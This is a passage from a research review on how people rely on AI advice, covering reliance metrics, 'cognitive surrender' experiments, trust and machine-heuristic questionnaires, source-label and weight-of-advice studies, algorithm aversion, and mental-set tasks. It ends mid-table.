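- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score possible at the handlers' own reliance level. That is the second team's score of 181 ÷ 200, or 90.5%.

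The handlers fell 10.5 points short of the benchmark. Of these, 4.5 came from following the AI too often (R − Rₘ) and 6 from following it in the wrong cases (Rₘ − B). Guo and colleagues call the two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by R − R₀, the most that combining person and machine could add. Here that is 10 points, so the losses are 0.45 and 0.60.

All of this depends on whether the handlers could have told the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. If they could not, the benchmark would fall from 95% to 85% and the ideal reliance level would rise to 100%, because the AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. A relative self-reliance of 0.25 would then be too high rather than too low. Schemmer and colleagues make the same distinction between random errors, which nobody can detect, and systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise. Anyone who calls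 low self-reliance a fault therefore has to identify the sign of error that people missed.

The benchmark is difficult to calculate for real cases because hardly any two are alike. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating it twice. Treating every outcome as predictable from the details of the case sets the benchmark too high, and grouping similar cases together sets it too low, so the true value is between the two.

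Their reanalysis of earlier experiments shows why the distinction matters. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human's opinion, and people did worse than the AI alone in almost every condition.

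### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a rigged wheel stopped at either 10 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel carried no information about Africa, so any influence from it was a mistake.

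Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to describing reliance on AI in the same way. Collins criticizes a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that a statistical model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched this figure. In the main part of the second experiment, the model was about 60% accurate. When it was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers without the model, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias.

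Collins points out that the workers could have avoided the effect only by ignoring the model completely, which would have been unreasonable given what the researchers had told them. For example, suppose a worker is 60% sure that a student will fail, the model predicts a pass, and its errors are unrelated to hers. If the model is right 85% of the time, the odds of a pass are (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.85 ÷ 0.15), or about 3.8 to 1. This is a probability of 79%, so she should switch. At the model's true accuracy of 60%, the odds are even and she would have no reason to switch, so her mistake was to believe what the researchers had told her.

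Collins also noticed that whenever a change in the procedure led workers to reject more wrong predictions, they also rejected more correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The workers had become less willing to follow the model but no better at telling when it was wrong.

The objection is strongest when people know only the AI's reputation, and weaker when the case itself contains contrary evidence. Rastogi and colleagues had built the second model without three facts that the workers could see, including how many hours a student studied. A worker who accepted a predicted pass for someone who never studied would be ignoring useful evidence. To test for fixed acceptance in this experiment, we would want to know whether workers rejected the model's predictions more often when the facts it lacked pointed the other way.

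Collins thinks that people more often give AI too little weight than too much, and cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 results from 106 experiments. It found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. This doesn't prove under-reliance, because the claims handlers also did slightly worse than their AI while accepting most of its errors. Collins's reanalysis of an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Among people who had chosen to use a forecasting model, those who could change ten of its estimates made those estimates less accurate.

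Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. A hospital that knew only that accuracy had not improved might blame too much trust in the AI and ask its radiologists to be more sceptical, which would probably make them less accurate.

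### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

The best-known recent evidence of excessive acceptance comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Thinking is commonly divided into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They distinguish offloading, in which the person continues to deliberate, from cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts the AI's answer without examining it instead of deliberating. They predict that the accuracy of a person who surrenders will match the AI's.

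They tested the prediction in three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think at first that it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

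People could choose whether to consult GPT-4o in a chat window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short and confident explanation. In Study 1, which took place in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the assistant. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when set to be wrong.

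Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Study 3, with 450 participants, paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. In both studies, everyone had access to the assistant on all but one puzzle, which served as the comparison.

| Study and condition | Right without AI | Right with access to AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
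|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) from their general readiness to accept it. To calculate d′, we convert each follow rate into a position on the normal curve (z) and subtract the position for wrong advice from the position for right advice. For Study 1 this is z(0.927) − z(0.798) = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62. Zero would mean that people could not tell right advice from wrong, so 0.62 indicates a weak ability. The readiness to accept is the average of the two positions with the sign reversed, which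 is −1.14. Zero would mean no leaning, and negative numbers mean a leaning towards acceptance. With the same ability and no leaning, people would have followed right advice 62% of the time and wrong advice 38% of the time.

The participants leaned strongly towards accepting, but this was not necessarily a mistake. With a d′ of 0.62, leaning this much maximises the number of correct decisions to accept or reject when an assistant is right two times in three. Many participants probably expected GPT-4o to be right more often than that on a short puzzle, and nobody told them that it would be wrong half the time.

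#### Did access to the assistant do harm?

The study is best known for the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, but that drop covers only the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong. Shaw and Nave report that about half of the assistant's answers in Study 1 were faulty. In Study 3, the overall accuracy they report is almost exactly midway between the figures for right and wrong advice, which confirms that the two were about equally common there. If the same was true of Study 1, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% for people without it. Access to the assistant therefore made people more accurate on average, even though it was wrong about half the time.

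The directly reported averages in Studies 2 and 3 agree. People did better with access in three of the four conditions and about equally well in the fourth, where pay and feedback had raised their unaided accuracy to 64.2%. If people in Study 1 would have behaved the same way with a more or less accurate assistant, access would have helped them as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved 67%.

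This rules out the simplest reading, that access to AI made people reason worse overall, but it doesn't show that they used the assistant well. They scored 51%, barely above the 50% they would have scored by always copying it. Someone who could always tell whether to trust the assistant or their own answer would have scored about 73%, by getting the 50% that the assistant got right and 45.8% of the rest. People also had ways to detect errors in the puzzles, such as adding up the prices of the bat and the ball.

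The follow rate of 79.8% also overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, but the group without AI allows a rough correction. It assumes that people who consulted the assistant would otherwise have solved 46% of the puzzles on which it gave wrong advice. This seems fair, because the published averages imply that people solved about 45% of the puzzles on which they did not consult it. They rejected wrong advice in 20% of cases, so they kept at most 20 of every 46 right answers they would have given alone. Their relative self-reliance was therefore at most about 0.44, while a similar calculation puts their relative AI reliance at 0.87 or more. By this estimate, people given wrong advice lost more than half of the right answers they would otherwise have given, which is stronger evidence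 of excessive acceptance than the follow rate.

#### How fixed was the acceptance?

Study 3 suggests that this acceptance was not very fixed. With pay and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice slightly more often. Their d′ rose from 0.31 to 1.22, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In the student predictions, by contrast, Collins saw people reject good and bad advice together. Shaw and Nave's participants could evidently detect many of the errors, but had not been trying hard enough or had not known that they needed to. Because pay and feedback were introduced together, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

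Time pressure lowered accuracy with and without the assistant. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave compared people who consulted the assistant at least twice with those who used it once or never. With no time limit, the regular users solved 80.0% of puzzles when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which averages 50%, against 51.5% for the others. With a 30-second limit, the regular users averaged about 42% and the others 34%. Even an unreliable assistant was worth consulting under a deadline, although people chose for themselves whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

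Confidence responded less than behaviour did to the assistant's errors. In Study 1, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Among those with the assistant, confidence was not reliably lower in people who had received more wrong answers. In Study 3, where people rated each answer separately, they were as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

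People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and their accuracy depended more on whether the assistant was right. This dependence was weaker among people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, though in Study 2 neither trait predicted who would follow the assistant once they had consulted it. The trust questions came after the puzzles, so people's experience with the assistant may have influenced how much trust they reported.

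Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, which goes further than their data. Someone who read the explanation, checked it badly and found it convincing would give the same final answer without having given up on thinking. The experiments also lasted only seven puzzles and did not vary how often the assistant had succeeded beforehand, so they cannot show that practice produced a mental set. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational. In an interview for Dolan's (2026) *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw described the main issue as calibration, "knowing when AI is helping you think".

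### Giving up the option to say "I don't know"

Every puzzle in those experiments required an answer, but at work people can often postpone a decision or admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found that AI advice discouraged this. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details rarely discussed online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or say that they did not know.

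In the first four experiments listed here, people chose whether to see the AI's answer, but in the last it appeared automatically. Where money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | People | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
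|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 812 in all | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 843 in all | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 853 in all | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 in the second experiment when no money was at stake, compared with 30 for people without AI. Answering so readily could lose them money. If the percentages in the table are shares of all six questions, people playing for money in the fourth experiment lost about 6.5 cents per question with AI and less than one cent without it.

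The researchers expected AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but the effect was about the same size with and without AI. Money led people with AI to ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and to get more answers right. The researchers conclude from this that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it.

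They also argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, the results cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Collins's objection applies here too. The researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, but the participants had no obvious way to know this. Current assistants are also better at such questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. A person used to assistants like these had some reason to expect a right answer and, if she expected one, little reason to decline to answer.

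The lost right answers are harder to justify. Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right alone and 9.2% right with AI, so they lost about two thirds of the answers they could have got right. Some of them may have been guessing, and it makes sense to give up a guess for advice. Others presumably remembered the film. Asking for a first answer and a confidence rating before showing the AI's answer would have shown whether people gave up only the answers they were unsure of.

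### Whether people notice that an adviser is bad

Varying the adviser's record is the most direct way to test whether acceptance responds to signs of error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

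In the first experiment, the 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they adjusted. When the assistant disagreed with them, students with the accurate assistant accepted its answer 80% of the time at first and 95% by the fourth conversation. Acceptance of the always-wrong assistant's answers fell from 56% to 35%. In the fifth conversation, about a question the student had been unsure of, 95% of students with the accurate assistant switched to its answer, as did 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong four times running. Unsure people change their minds easily, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, the students had noticed the errors, rating how often the inaccurate assistant was wrong at 5.6 out of 7, against 3.0 for the accurate one.

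Without feedback, students no longer adjusted their reliance to the assistant's accuracy. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, students accepted a consistently accurate assistant's answer 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one's 21% of the time. Without it, they accepted 38% and 48%, following the inaccurate assistant at least as readily as the accurate one. The assistant had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for both true and false answers, so an ordinary assistant's unintended mistakes might be easier to spot. On the other hand, the students' instructions warned them that the assistant might be wrong, and many office workers get no such warning.

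The students without feedback probably lacked information, since similar students changed their behaviour within four conversations once they could see the results. The first group's acceptance rates alone would make them look completely fixed. Staff under uncontrolled use are in much the same position, so an evaluator cannot tell from a low self-reliance score whether they have a fixed habit or don't know the error rate. The evaluator could separate the two by giving staff quick feedback for a while and then measuring again, using cases in which something on file contradicts the assistant. If staff now reject more of its wrong answers and still accept the right ones, they had been missing information. If they have seen it fail on similar cases and still accept answers that the file contradicts, fixed acceptance becomes the more likely explanation.

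## Measuring the belief that machines judge better than people

Staff who keep accepting answers that the file contradicts may do so from habit, or because they believe that machines judge better than people. This belief is hard to measure, partly because it compares machines with people, so questions about AI alone cannot reveal it. The belief may also be correct, and a high opinion of an assistant that deserves it is not a prejudice. Researchers have tried asking people directly, changing the stated source of an answer, and measuring how far advice moves people's estimates.

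### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. People rate twelve statements about a particular system, such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested it on 270 Americans, who read about a self-driving car, a phone-plan adviser or a medical app that had worked well or badly. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer all the statements consistently, was 0.94, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for systems that had worked well, and people with higher scores were more willing to use the system. The scale therefore seems a good measure of trust in one system but a poor way to detect a general belief, because a high score may only mean that the system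 works.

McGrath and colleagues also measured people's general tendency to trust machines, before they read about any system. This tendency correlated with trust in the particular system when it had worked well (0.41 to 0.67), but hardly at all when it had worked badly (−0.09 to 0.15). A bad record evidently outweighed people's general outlook, even though they only read about the systems and did not use them. General scales can also be ambiguous. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* quotes the statement "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", and someone who agrees with that may be quite ready to drop a bad adviser.

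None of these statements compares machines with people. A doctor could trust her software but trust a senior colleague more. The *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines perform better than humans, is closer to the belief in question. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) used an early measure of it with three statements: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions do not harm others. The measure's low alpha of 0.56 is unsurprising, because someone can think machines are objective without thinking they are ethical or harmless.

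Yang and Sundar developed a more careful scale in *Machine heuristic* (2024), using three surveys with a total of 1,129 people. It has seven statements and six groups of words that people associate with machines (expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex). Some of these associations are unflattering, and *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* distinguishes a positive heuristic (machines are more accurate and precise than people) from a negative one (machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements). One person can hold both, so an average score may hide a strong belief about one kind of task.

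Machine-heuristic scores do not reliably predict a preference for machines. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, an experiment with 291 American adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted a fact-checker more when its interface triggered the positive machine heuristic more strongly. But in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) found that people thought AI fact-checks were lower in quality than human ones, even though the AI fact-checks triggered a stronger machine heuristic.

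*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that attitudes predict behaviour. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate overall. Because the questions came first, experience with the task cannot have influenced the answers, as it may have done in Shaw and Nave's experiments. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious workers. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and they might have been less accurate than the enthusiasts if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

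Asking about a specific task is probably better than asking about machines in general. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, from 0 for AI to 100 for a human. The average was 62.9, and they leaned towards AI only on technology and software. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting deception departed further from its scores (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who thought the average person was better (0.29).

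An evaluator could ask people how many of 100 similar cases the assistant would get right, and how many an experienced colleague would. The claims handlers in the earlier example were right in 75% of cases before they saw any advice, and their AI was right in 85%. A handler who answers 95 for the AI and 60 for the colleague believes the gap is 35 points, when it is actually 10. The evaluator can then correct that belief and see whether the handler's behaviour changes.

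Open questions can reveal beliefs that a scale might miss. In interviews for *When the source is a bot*, one chatbot user said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" About a dozen participants reasoned similarly about the chatbot, but none did about Google. Such answers depend on people knowing their own assumptions and being willing to state them.

### Label experiments

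A label experiment avoids this dependence. Researchers show everyone the same answers but randomly vary who appears to have supplied them. If people accept an answer more often under one label, the difference must come from what they assume about the source.

Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, asked 103 people, about half of them students, to judge 30 prepared answers as correct or incorrect. Fifteen answers were labelled "Source: ChatGPT" and fifteen "Source: Computer", each with a matching icon. Ten were right answers to trick puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, ten were tempting wrong answers to such puzzles, and ten were right answers to simple sums such as 3 + 4. The researchers wrote two matched sets of problems and, for each person, randomly chose which set got which label.

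| Answer shown | Accepted as ChatGPT's | Accepted as a computer's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a trick puzzle | 51.1% | 47.4% | 3.7 points |
| Tempting wrong answer | 54.2% | 50.3% | 3.9 points |
| Right answer to a simple sum | 98.6% | 92.4% | 6.2 points |
| All answers | 68.0% | 63.4% | 4.6 points |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the plausible range is 1.8 to 7.4 points). When Fabio and colleagues analyzed each kind of answer separately, they found a reliable effect only for the sums, where the odds of acceptance were six times higher under the ChatGPT label. Almost everyone accepted the sums under either label, so a small difference in acceptance produced a large odds ratio. For the puzzles, the odds were 1.17 times higher, which could be due to chance.

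People could not tell right puzzle answers from wrong ones under either label (d′ was −0.08 for ChatGPT and −0.07 for the computer). They also showed no sign of accepting ChatGPT's answers with less scrutiny. They spent 12.6 seconds on answers labelled as ChatGPT's and 11.5 seconds on those labelled as the computer's, although this difference was not reliable once the researchers reduced the influence of very slow responses.

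The results for the sums suggest that people trusted a "computer" less, rather than that they had special faith in ChatGPT. In a pretest without labels, 35 other people accepted every correct sum. Compared with them, participants accepted fewer sums from a "computer" and no more from ChatGPT. Much of that gap came from nine participants who rejected at least two of the ten sums. Without them, it shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.7, though the overall difference remains at 3.9. Because both labels named a machine, the experiment cannot show whether people think machines judge better than people. Testing that would require a third label naming a person, and preferably a fourth condition with no label.

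The label effect was unrelated to people's scores on a trust questionnaire (a correlation of 0.01). Trust may still matter, because the measure of each person's label effect was mostly noise, with a reliability (alpha) of 0.11. An experiment of this length can measure the label effect in a group, but not reliably enough to identify which individuals defer to a label.

An earlier experiment did compare a machine with people. It gave 154 online workers 18 word puzzles, where they had to find a word that goes with three others ("ball" for "base", "room" and "bowling"). They answered, received advice or a chance to buy it, and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some workers read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles, and others read that it was the consensus of other people. Workers changed their answer 31% of the time when the advice was labeled as the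 algorithm's and 18% of the time when it was labeled as the crowd's.

The researchers also reported that 66.5% of final answers were right with the algorithm's advice, compared with 79.7% with the crowd's, and took this as a sign of misplaced faith. But the published counts imply that the groups already differed before they saw any advice, when 59% of answers were right in the algorithm group and 73% in the crowd group. Advice then improved accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 8 points and 7 points. The difference in first answers also exaggerates the gap in how often people changed their answers, since someone who is wrong has more reason to change. People changed 68% of wrong first answers with the algorithm and 60% with the crowd. After allowing for first answers and other differences, the researchers still found that the odds of changing were 1.9 times higher with the algorithm.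 The experiment is decent evidence that people listen more to an algorithm than to a crowd on word puzzles, but not that listening made them less accurate.

On health questions, however, labeling a source as AI tends to make it less credible or persuasive. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which readers rated the credibility of advice from a human nurse at 3.53 out of 5, against 3.13 for an "AI nurse" and 3.21 for ChatGPT. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), two groups debated the same chatbot about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that they believed, but one group thought the chatbot was a person. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points in that group and by 7 in the group that knew it was an AI.

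Ballot and colleagues also gave the AI group a machine-heuristic questionnaire. People with higher scores had changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). But the chatbot was more persuasive when it was labelled as human, so the correlation alone could mislead an evaluator into concluding that faith in machines made it persuasive. Participants answered the questionnaire after the debate, so those who had found the chatbot convincing may have rated machines more highly as a result.

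### Weight of advice

Accepting or rejecting an answer is a crude measure when the answer is a number, because people can move part of the way. Researchers therefore ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate, and calculate:

Weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Suppose a planner expects to need 60 pallets, an AI assistant advises 80, and he settles on 75. The weight he gives the advice is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. It would be 0 if he ignored the advice and 1 if he adopted it completely. If the same advice from a colleague would have moved him only to 66, its weight would be 0.30, and the difference of 0.45 would measure how much more he listens to the machine.

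In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure with 202 people who guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates, and the other half read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those who read about the algorithm and 0.30 among the others, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.42).

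A higher weight for the machine is not necessarily too high. If neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises error is:

Best weight = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

Two equally good judges should each move halfway towards the other's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues note that people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, which makes their estimates less accurate. In their experiment, the advice was close to the true answer of 164 pounds, so people would have done best to adopt it almost completely, and those who listened more to the algorithm were making a smaller mistake.

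Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. If the advice is 80, a planner who moves from 79 to 80 scores 1. Researchers usually cut off values below 0 and above 1. An average of 0.45 can mean that everyone moved nearly halfway to the advice or that 45% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it, so an evaluator should look at the distribution of scores. Like relative self-reliance, the measure also requires people to commit to a first answer, which they may not do in ordinary work.

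### Appreciation or aversion?

Logg and colleagues' finding seemed to contradict a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another person's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, people chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm perform, chose it more often than the human forecast. Logg and colleagues' own participants had not seen their algorithm fail either. People may expect a lot from a machine at first and then judge its errors harshly. Researchers call this combination the *perfect automation schema*, and *Construction and validation of an updated perfect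 automation schema (uPAS) scale* offers a questionnaire with separate parts for high expectations and low forgiveness. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that past mistakes usually count more against AI advisers than against human ones.

In Logg and colleagues' experiments, algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it.

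A review that tried to reconcile such findings, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 people. It found that people favoured AI (d = 0.27) only where they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Elsewhere they were averse to it (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it. The table shows the breakdown of results from the review's supplement, excluding eight outliers. The last column gives the range in which about 80% of comparable new studies should fall.

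| How people see the task | Average preference for AI (d) | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, no need for personal treatment | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, no need for personal treatment | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

A new study could well find aversion to AI even on the tasks that favour it most. The reviewed articles also date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI. Ballot and colleagues, however, suspect that people have grown warier of chatbots, at least on health.

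Results also depend on the method. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation of AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, in which people rated AI and human advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. A questionnaire may therefore overstate how much a group would defer in practice.

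As of 2026, the evidence does not support the claim that people generally assume machines are superior. Most people seem to have different expectations for different tasks. Professionals do too. The investment experts in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* believed that AI could make good use of explicit knowledge but doubted its grasp of tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. An office could still be an exception, especially if its staff have used a good AI assistant for years and have rarely seen it fail.

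### When a correct belief becomes a fixed one

A planner may learn, correctly, that an AI assistant forecasts sales of established products better than he does, because it can use years of sales figures. If he then gives its forecast the same weight for a new product with no sales history, he is relying on the belief where the reason for it no longer applies. A single measurement of his trust could not distinguish the two situations. An evaluator has to vary the assistant's accuracy, make sure people know about the change, and see whether they adjust how much they rely on the assistant.

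Suppose people's own typical error is 20 pallets. The evaluator shows them an adviser's past results, with a typical error of 10, 20 or 40 pallets, and labels the adviser as an AI or a colleague. The weights in the last two columns are invented to illustrate what she might find.

| Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Responds to the record (AI / colleague) | Fixed belief in machines (AI / colleague) |
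|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.15 |

A telling sign of this belief is that people hardly discount the AI's advice as its record gets worse, but discount a colleague's advice normally. If they keep giving both a lot of weight, they are ignoring records in general, and the problem has little to do with machines. It is better to show participants actual results than to quote an accuracy figure, which they may not believe.

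To test whether the belief carries over from one task to another, the evaluator could have one group make forecasts for established products with an excellent assistant while another group does so without one. Both groups would then make forecasts for new products with an assistant whose poor record on such products they have seen. If the first group gives the assistant's forecasts more weight, their good experience has influenced them on a task where it doesn't apply. The evaluator should then show everyone the outcome of each forecast. A difference between the groups that persists is much better evidence of a fixed belief than one that disappears after a few outcomes, which reflects only a poor first guess.

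Existing studies cover parts of this design. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews research showing that people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones when they can see the results. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this did not change how workers treated the next seven. They suggest that the workers may have held beliefs too strong for three examples to shift, or may have judged each figure on its own. Nobody told the workers which figures were wrong, so many may not have noticed any difference in quality.

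People can misjudge advisers even after seeing their results. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people, and notes that most earlier evidence comes from single decisions. Experienced participants favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. People could similarly make the mistake of preferring an AI assistant that is usually slightly better than a colleague but occasionally makes a very serious error. Evaluators should therefore include rare, serious errors in the adviser's record, as well as varying how often the adviser is right.

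## Testing for a mental set with problems that have a simpler solution

To test for a mental set, a researcher has to give people a problem that has a simpler solution than the one they are used to, and record which solution they use. A questionnaire cannot detect a mental set, because people, like the chess players, often don't notice that they have one. Luchins used problems about jars of water, and later researchers have used shapes on a screen and computer code.

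### A shortcut in plain sight

The simpler solution is hard to overlook in the learned strategy–direct strategy (LS-DS) task. In *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022) gave this task to 67 American undergraduates. A computer briefly showed the positions of two squares, and the student had to click those positions in order. A triangle then appeared, and clicking it completed the trial. Students learned this three-click sequence by trial and error, typically needing eight trials at each of three training levels.

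They then did 48 test trials in random order. In half of these, the triangle stayed hidden until the student had clicked both squares. In the other half, it was visible from the start and the student could click it straight away. Those trials were critical problems, because both methods worked. On average, students took the shortcut on only 10% of them, and seven of the 67 students used it more than half the time.

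Eye-tracking suggested that the students had seen the triangle. Before starting the long sequence, they looked at its position more often when it was visible than when it was hidden. They may have looked only because they would need to click it last, but it is unlikely that most of them missed the only shape on the screen.

Next, the students watched a short video twice. It showed one group the shortcut and the other group the sequence they already knew. Everyone then did another 48 trials.

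| Video | Mostly used the shortcut before | Mostly used the shortcut after | Average use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the shortcut | 4 of 34 | 24 of 34 | 65% |
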